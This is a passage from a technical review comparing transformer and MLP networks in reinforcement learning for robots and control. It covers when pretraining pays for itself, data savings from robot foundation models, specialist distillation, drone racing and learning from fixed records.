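where Aⱼ is the weight on token j. Four equal weights give an entropy of 1.39. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Their method, Transformer Q-Learning (TQL), adds a term to the loss that rewards higher entropy. The strength of this term rises when a layer's entropy is below a chosen target and falls when it is above, so the attention doesn't have to become uniform. Each layer has its own strength, with a separate one for the token that produces the value estimate.

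With this control, performance improved by 43% from the smallest critic to the largest, averaged over 25 tasks. Over the same range, performance with earlier kinds of critic, including an MLP, fell by about 11% on average. The comparison did not include a large regularised critic like BRC's.

TQL succeeded 40% of the time across the 25 tasks, compared with 27% for FQL, a method with an MLP critic. Both derive the policy from the critic in the same way and learn from the same recordings, so this is evidence that a transformer critic can learn more from a fixed dataset. But the average depends heavily on one group of tasks in which a robot arm moves two cubes, where TQL succeeded 67% of the time and FQL 29%. On one set of puzzles, the success rates were 32% and 30%. The entropy control also required extra tuning, and Dong and colleagues ran each agent only three times.

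TQL's success is a little surprising given the theory of sparse selection, in which attention saves data by concentrating on the few tokens that matter. TQL gives each sensor reading and each component of the action its own token, and most of these probably matter at every step. Spreading attention out might hurt an agent that has to pick one object out of fifty, unless the designer set a lower target for the spread.

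### Results by study

No single multiplier describes how much more data a transformer needs. The clearest ratio comes from comparing the Decision Transformer with CQL. The Decision Transformer needed four times as much data, but the advantage reversed when the rewards were moved to the end of the episode. Several other studies compared scores on equal data without measuring how much each network needed. Only Parisotto and colleagues trained one agent on many distinct tasks, and they compared the transformer with an LSTM rather than an MLP.

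| Study | What differed | Who needed less data |
|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues, rewards at every step | Network, algorithm, length of history | CQL with MLPs: about 5% of the data against 20% |
| Bhargava and colleagues, rewards moved to the end | Network, algorithm, length of history | Decision Transformer |
| Bhargava and colleagues, cloning 200 demonstrations | Network | Not measured; MLP scored higher on the harder tasks |
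| Emmons and colleagues | Network, length of history, tuning | Not measured; similar scores on equal data |
| Omori and colleagues | Network, filtering, length of history | MLP slightly ahead after training on 10% of episodes |
| Ni and colleagues | Transformer or LSTM | LSTM on most short-memory tasks, transformer on long-memory ones |
| Kachaev and colleagues | Network, length of history | Not measured; about level on MuJoCo, transformer ahead on two of three ManiSkill3 tasks |
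| Parisotto and colleagues | GTrXL or LSTM, number of parameters | GTrXL on a maze that requires memory |
| Dong and colleagues | Critic network, tuning | Not measured; transformer scored higher on equal data |

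## When pretraining pays for itself, and what to use where experience is scarce

Most of the agents in those comparisons started from random weights. A pretrained network can learn a new task from less experience, as the tests of Arnold and BRC showed, but pretraining also requires experience. Whether it saves effort overall depends on how many new tasks follow and how hard each kind of experience is to collect.

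### The break-even rule

Suppose pretraining takes P steps. Each new task then takes f steps of fine-tuning, where an untrained network would need s steps to reach the same performance. The saving per task is s − f, so pretraining pays for itself after

K = P / (s − f)

new tasks. If P is 50 million, s is 5 million and f is 1 million, K is 12.5, and pretraining pays from the thirteenth task on. Someone with only five new tasks would do better to train from scratch, which takes 25 million steps instead of 55 million.

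If pretraining runs in a simulator and the new tasks run on a real robot, where each step costs 1,000 times as much, the 50 million simulated steps cost as much as 50,000 real ones. The first new task saves 4 million real steps, 80 times that amount. This only works if the simulator is realistic enough for the pretraining to help on the robot.

The user may also want to solve some of the pretraining tasks themselves. If there are M of these, and each would have taken s steps from scratch, pretraining adds only P − Ms steps. In the example, ten such tasks would have taken 50 million steps separately, so pretraining adds none. Gupta and colleagues' MetaMorph saved experience on the pretraining tasks themselves, because its 100 million iterations replaced 500 million for separate MLPs. If it had been used only to prepare for new robots, it would have taken 30 to 40 of them to save as many iterations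 as pretraining used, assuming 5 million iterations per robot from scratch and two to three times fewer after pretraining.

Pretraining is harder to justify when the learner is efficient. If a better algorithm cut s to 2 million and f to half a million, pretraining would save only 1.5 million steps per new task, and K would rise to 33.3. Pretraining that looks worthwhile compared with a slow baseline may therefore not be worthwhile compared with an agent like BRC.

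The rule also applies when comparing two pretrained networks. Suppose a transformer takes 50 million steps to pretrain and 1 million to learn each new task, while an MLP takes 30 million and 2 million. The transformer then needs fewer total steps if there are more than 20 new tasks. Studies rarely report all four numbers for networks trained on the same tasks. Wen and colleagues came close in their StarCraft test, where both networks had the same pretraining, but which network did better depended on the battle and the amount of new data.

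### How much robot data fine-tuning saves

Most large robot networks learn by imitation, so their training data is measured in demonstrations or hours of recording. The most careful measurements come from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025). In this study, the Toyota Research Institute pretrained a transformer on about 1,700 hours of robot recordings covering more than 500 tasks, fine-tuned it on individual tasks, and compared it with the same architecture trained from scratch on each task. Each policy made 50 attempts at every real task and usually 200 at every simulated one. The judges of the real attempts did not know which policy they were watching.

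On five long kitchen tasks in simulation, none of which appeared in pretraining, the fine-tuned network needed less than 30% as much data as the network trained from scratch to reach the same performance. The reduction was larger on a real robot setting a breakfast table. The pretrained network completed more of the task's stages with 15% of the demonstrations than the network trained from scratch did with all of them. The evaluation data for *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026) list 229 demonstrations for this task, so the pretrained network used about 34 and needed about 195 fewer.

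Applying the break-even rule requires converting demonstrations into hours. Barreiros and colleagues report that their pretraining data include 468 hours of remote-controlled robot operation, 45 hours of remote-controlled operation in simulation, 32 hours recorded with handheld grippers and about 1,150 hours from a public collection. If each breakfast demonstration takes five minutes, including the time to reset the table, 195 of them take about 16 hours. The 545 hours that the institute recorded itself would then break even after 34 such tasks. If the public recordings took as much effort per hour, including them would raise that number to 105.

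The from-scratch network in this calculation never finished setting the table in its 50 attempts, even with all 229 demonstrations. The pretrained network did better with 15% of the data, but the policy it beat was of little practical use. Nobody measured how many demonstrations a from-scratch network would need to set the table reliably, so s is unknown for that level of performance. In such a case, the main benefit of pretraining is better performance than the available demonstrations could otherwise provide.

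The amount of pretraining also affects f. Barreiros and colleagues pretrained more versions on a quarter, a half and all of their own tasks, adding the public data only in the largest version. With 15% of the new tasks' data, performance rose with each increase in pretraining data. They suggest that a smaller pretraining set may be enough when there is plenty of data for the new task.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained network did about as well as single-task networks in simulation on tasks in its training data, and worse than them on the real robot under normal conditions. Fine-tuning put it ahead on average, especially when conditions differed from those in training. In simulation, the fine-tuned network was clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under altered ones. Fine-tuning could also do harm. On a task that involved turning a cup upside down, the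 fine-tuned network succeeded only 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of its 200 attempts the robot never left its starting position.

Because both networks had the same architecture, these results support pretraining but aren't evidence for or against attention. Barreiros and colleagues warn that details such as data normalisation can matter more than architecture or algorithm. They also calculate that 50 attempts usually give a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, so an apparent difference between networks in a small robot study can easily be noise.

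### Pretraining on half a million hours

The company Generalist AI has pretrained on far more data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist says the dataset for the model's successor, GEN-1 (April 2026), exceeds half a million hours and comes from people wearing low-cost recording devices, with no robot data. Fine-tuning is therefore GEN-1's first training on either the robot or the task, and it takes about one hour of robot data per task.

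Generalist gives average success rates of 19% for a GEN-0 network without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. These averages match the figures for three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The rise from 19% to 64% is the better evidence for pretraining, because both figures come from versions of the same model. GEN-1 also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model, so more pretraining explains only part of its further gain.

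A little task data was not always enough. In the GEN-0 experiments, more pretraining raised success on real robots even with just 5.6 hours of task data, but the best results used more than 550 hours. Generalist also fitted the prediction error on a new task to a power law,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data and D_c and α are constants for that task. Under such a law, each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same proportion. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would lower the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. The later hours of pretraining would then reduce f much less than the early ones.

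The newest model needs very little task data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks with one 3-to-12-second demonstration in the model's input and no change to its weights. After ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), the average was 83%. The tasks were short and simple, such as twisting the lid off a jar, and the pretraining had run for more than eight months. Generalist did not train the model specifically to learn from demonstrations in its input, whereas AMAGO and AdA were trained throughout to adapt.

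If half a million hours of pretraining saved 100 hours of robot data on each new task, the pretraining would pay for itself after 5,000 tasks, assuming an hour of each costs the same. If an hour of wearable recording costs a tenth as much as an hour on a robot, it would pay for itself after 500. A company with many customers might reach that number, but a laboratory with six tasks would not. The laboratory can still benefit if another group releases a pretrained model, since it then pays almost nothing for P and gains from any reduction in s.

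### Improving a released model on many tasks at once

The owner of such a model can improve it on each task separately or on many together. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using π0.5, a released vision-language-action model, which is a large transformer that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The tasks were to pick up various household objects in simulated homes, and π0.5 succeeded about 30% of the time before further training.

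The model practised each task for 20 episodes in each of ten rounds, so 16 tasks took 3,200 episodes, whether one model learned them together or 16 copies learned one each. The researchers tried three ways of learning from this practice: cloning the model's own successful episodes, freezing the model and using a learned critic to choose the best of 32 proposed actions, and using the critic to retrain the model. Both methods with a critic beat cloning by a wide margin.

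With the frozen model, joint training on 16 tasks took 2.9 times fewer gradient steps than 16 separate runs and gave similar improvements. It saved computation but not experience, because the number of episodes was the same. The single-task experts still performed slightly better on average.

The saving in experience came on new tasks, which required no further practice. As the number of training tasks rose to 144, the methods with a critic improved on the original model by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes with familiar objects, and by up to 39 points with new objects. Training on a single task tended to make the model worse at handling other objects. The 144 tasks took no more episodes together than they would have separately, so the improvement on other tasks required no extra episodes.

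Transfer depended on how the training tasks differed as well as how many there were. Training with one object in 16 scenes hardly helped with new objects, whereas training with more objects, each in one scene, helped with both new objects and new scenes. Much of the transfer was between objects that require a similar grasp. For example, success with forks and knives rose once the training tasks included spatulas. On LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks differ more from one another, Korniak and colleagues found forgetting but no comparable gains on new tasks.

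The critic in these experiments was an MLP whose inputs were an average of the transformer's internal features, the robot's own state and the proposed actions. Residual connections raised success by more than 10 percentage points over a plain MLP critic, in line with the BRC results. But when several tasks shared a critic, predicting values over bins did worse than training with ordinary squared error. Korniak and colleagues suspect this was because returns differed too much between tasks. BRC rescales each task's rewards to fit a common set of bins, which may be why the bins worked there.

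### A cheap simulator and an expensive robot

When simulated steps take little compute, designers can train a separate specialist for each task and then distil the specialists into one network for the robot. In *UniDex-ViTac* (Lee, Heo and Yang, 2026), a robot hand learned to grasp and lift ten objects, including a mug, a power drill and a wooden block. Each specialist was an MLP with four hidden layers, trained by PPO in 8,192 parallel copies of the simulator to correct a motion taken from a video of a human hand. Training all ten specialists and recording 10,000 successful lifts took about two days on one graphics card.

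| Agent | Information available | Average success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten MLP specialists | Exact object pose, weight and friction, contact forces, a human motion to follow | 94.3% |
| One MLP trained jointly by reinforcement learning | The same | 56.0% |
| One transformer trained on the specialists' recordings | Depth-camera points, joint positions, four touch signals | 68.3% |

The joint MLP made 10,000 updates, as many as the ten specialists combined, so separate training gave a much better result for the same number of updates. The transformer also beat the joint MLP, 68.3% to 56.0%, despite having far less information. That comparison is less direct, because the transformer's score comes from a separate final test and the joint MLP's from the end of training, and because the two networks learned in different ways.

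The specialists' 26-point lead over the transformer reflects both the transformer's generality and its more limited information. The specialists were given the object's exact position and a reference motion to follow, while the transformer had to work from its sensors. The gap ranged from 3.6 points for a bottle of bleach to 46.8 for the mug. Lee, Heo and Yang did not report results for specialists limited to the same sensors, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from missing information.

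Attention alone did not guarantee good results either. Two transformer policies learned from the same 10,000 recordings and received the same inputs, including the object's identity and exact pose. The one that predicted 30 future actions at a time succeeded in 53.4% of trials, while the other, a standard behaviour-cloning transformer, succeeded in 20.2%. The comparison did not include an MLP student, so a simpler network might also have learned well from the recordings.

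On the physical robot, the final transformer succeeded in 73 of 110 attempts, including 31 of the 50 that used objects absent from training. It had no real-world demonstrations, fine-tuning or other training, but the robot learned only one skill.

Robots trained in simulation also have to cope with errors in the simulated physics. A common precaution is domain randomisation, which varies quantities such as weight and friction during training. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested several ranges with three algorithms. The narrowest range varied each body's mass by up to 15%, while the widest varied it from half to 1.8 times its normal value. Randomisation could help all three algorithms, but wider ranges were not consistently better, even when they included the test conditions. This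 is a reason for designers with a fast simulator to test a few ranges before making the training as varied as possible. These tests moved policies between simulated conditions, so the best range for a real robot may differ.

### When training time is scarce

When a simulator takes little compute to run, the main limit on training may be how soon someone needs a working policy. Hamed and colleagues compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer environment steps, but PPO often reached a good score in less time because it ran 2,048 copies of the simulator at once.

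For example, suppose that in a simulator PPO needs 50 million steps and collects 100,000 per second, while SAC needs 1 million and collects 200 per second. PPO finishes in about 8 minutes and SAC in 83. On a single real robot that takes 20 steps per second, SAC would be faster, taking 14 hours while PPO would take 29 days.

The gap in the study also reflects how each algorithm was run. SAC and TD-MPC2 used their standard single-environment setups, and versions designed for parallel simulation might have narrowed it. But parallel simulation alone may not be enough, because SAC was still far slower than PPO when Joshi and colleagues used it for both on Meta-World.

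The break-even rule can be applied to hours as well as steps. Pretraining for 50 million steps takes 8 minutes at 100,000 steps per second and nearly six days at 100 steps per second. A transformer that processes a long history slows both pretraining and fine-tuning, so it can save steps on every new task and still take longer overall. On a robot, the speed at which the transformer can act also matters, and distilling it into an MLP may help, as it did for Xiong and colleagues.

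### One body with its full state visible

A policy that receives a racing drone's motion and the position of the next gates as input has little need for attention or memory. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one MLP by PPO on many simulated tracks and tested it on tracks it had never flown. They wanted it to fly new tracks without any practice, because a crash at racing speed often destroys the drone and practising on each track with real hardware would be very expensive.

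The input contains about 40 numbers, including the drone's orientation and velocity, its previous action, and the relative positions of the next two gates. The next gate always fills the same entries in the list, whichever track the drone is on. The designers have therefore already selected the relevant objects, which attention would otherwise have to learn to do.

Green and colleagues scored each policy by its success rate divided by its lap time in seconds, averaged over the test tracks. A drone that completed every lap in five seconds would score 0.2. The MLP scored 0.1652. An LSTM trained on the same observations took longer to train and run, and scored 0.1431, mainly because it completed fewer laps. This suggests that memory was unnecessary here, but it is only indirect evidence about transformers, which might have handled the history better or worse than the LSTM did.

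The choice of training tracks had a larger effect than the choice of network. The best generator drew a smooth curve through space and placed gates along it, so every track was possible to fly. Placing the gates at random halved the MLP's score to 0.0807. In a separate test, replacing a track once the drone's reward on it stopped changing gave a further gain of about 10%. A project with limited time may benefit more from better training tasks than from a more complex network.

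The generalist was 14.5% slower on four standard tracks than specialists trained on each one, but it succeeded 69.8% of the time on unfamiliar test tracks, none of which the specialists completed. It also completed all four standard tracks on a real drone. For one known course with a good simulator, a specialist is still the better choice, but the generalist is safer if the course may change on the day.

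The advantage of a simple input shrinks when the drone has to find the gates in camera images. Green and colleagues added a small convolutional network for the camera version, and the score fell to 0.0522. The drone still succeeded on 60.8% of attempts, so the lower score reflects slower flight as well as more failures.

### A large generalist with small specialists

When a real robot has a released model and little time for practice, the model may already do most of a task and fail only at one delicate stage, such as pushing a plug into a socket. Retraining the whole transformer for that stage takes a lot of computation and can damage other skills. In Korniak and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 was retrained on 144 tasks with a critic and then succeeded only 12% of the time with wine bottles, which it had not been trained on. The original model did much better. When they froze the model and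 used an MLP critic to choose among its proposed actions, it succeeded 44% of the time with the bottles, although retraining did better on average.

*RouteRLT*, a system that Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene*, leaves the transformer in charge by default and adds small MLPs for the difficult stages. Each specialist has two hidden layers of 256 units. It receives a summary of the transformer's internal features, the robot's joint readings and the actions that the transformer proposes. Apart from an optional term for smoothness, its policy minimises

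−λ_Q Q(s, μ) + λ_ref · mean[(μ − a)²]

where μ is the specialist's action, a is the transformer's proposal and Q is the critic's estimate of the return. The second term keeps the specialist close to the proposal. In simulation, training gradually raised λ_Q from 0.05 to 0.45 and lowered λ_ref from 7 to 2.5. The specialist thus starts out close to a policy that partly works and departs from it as the critic becomes more reliable, which avoids much of the random exploration that an untrained network needs.

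A small recurrent network determines when each specialist takes over. Timing matters because the transformer plans several actions ahead. When RouteRLT finished the planned actions before handing over control, success on 130 simulated episodes fell from 91.5% to 86.2%. An MLP that read six past summaries timed the handovers just as well as the recurrent network, so a short window of history was again enough.

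The physical test was to pick up a connector and insert it into a port with 1 mm of clearance. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 48 demonstrations and froze it. The transformer completed 3 of 35 attempts alone and 23 with two specialists. That difference is far too large to be noise, but the combined system had more experience to draw on, because the specialists also learned from 70 practice runs by the transformer, further practice of their own, and corrections from a human operator. Fine-tuning the transformer on the same additional data might have helped it too.

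The gains varied with the underlying model. In simulation, specialists raised a small model, SmolVLA, from 17 to 21 successes in 30 long episodes. The same procedure did not improve any of four stronger models on these episodes, and two of them each had one fewer success. A specialist is most useful when the generalist repeatedly fails at a stage designers can identify, and adds little when the generalist already succeeds nearly every time.

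This arrangement also changes when pretraining is worthwhile. The transformer's pretraining covers the broad skills, and each specialist needs practice only on its own stage. A laboratory that uses a released transformer therefore mostly has to provide practice for the specialists. But each specialist depends on the features of one particular transformer, so Zhu and colleagues had to train new specialists for every transformer they tried.

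### Records that nobody can extend

Sometimes the agent cannot practise at all and must learn from existing records. A hospital can't let an untrained agent experiment on patients, and a building operator may have a year of heating records but no permission to try unusual settings. When the record contains between f and s steps, the agent can reach the target only with pretraining. With f at 1 million and s at 5 million, a record of 2 million steps is enough for the pretrained network but not for the untrained one. With 10 million steps, either would reach the target.

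Direct comparisons of transformers and MLPs on small fixed datasets, such as those by Bhargava, Omori and their colleagues, use simulated robots. MLPs do slightly better in these comparisons, although the best way to train them depends on when rewards arrive. The results are a reasonable starting point for other datasets, but the ranking could change for patients or buildings, where important readings may be missing and a decision may take hours or days to have an effect.

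A network that can use history has an advantage when the current observation leaves out relevant information, but with little data it is hard to learn which parts of the history matter. For example, 300 patients with hourly readings over ten days provide 72,000 steps but only 300 separate courses of illness. A transformer that reads the whole stay would have to learn what to attend to from those 300 examples. An MLP given the latest readings and a few averages chosen by a doctor has less to learn, although it will miss anything the doctor leaves out. For a building, the temperatures of the last few hours might serve the same purpose as those averages.

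Settings are also harder to choose when nobody can test the policy. Researchers who cloned the best episodes in D4RL could try several cut-offs in the simulator and keep the one that worked best. A hospital can't do that, so published scores for heavily tuned methods may be too optimistic for this kind of use. A method with few settings is safer, and so is a policy that stays close to decisions already in the record.

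If a transformer pretrained on similar tasks is available, the small record can be used to fine-tune it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The State of Reinforcement Finetuning for Transformer-Based Agents*, using few-shot offline datasets in simulated environments. Combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning consistently improved on the baseline reinforcement learning methods. The pretraining tasks would have to resemble the new one, so a model trained on robots is unlikely to help with drug dosing.

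### Choosing a network and a training method

| Situation | Sensible first choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few tasks, full state visible | A regularised MLP for each task | Too few tasks to repay pretraining |
| Many related tasks with one body, full state visible | One regularised MLP trained on varied tasks | Attention has little to select |
| Different bodies, or relevant objects that change with each request | A transformer whose tokens share descriptions across tasks | What the network learns about one part or object can apply to others |
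| The agent must recall a detail from a long history | A transformer trained to adapt | Recurrent networks can lose the detail, and an MLP's input becomes very long |
| Cheap simulator, costly robot | MLP specialists in simulation, distilled into one network | Real training steps can fall to zero |
| Cheap simulator, little time | PPO in many parallel environments | Faster in hours despite using more steps |
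| Little practice on a real robot, pretrained model available | The frozen model, with small MLPs for the stages where it fails | Practice goes only where it is needed |
| A small fixed record, no suitable pretrained model | An MLP with few settings that stays close to the recorded decisions | Nobody can collect more data or safely test many versions |
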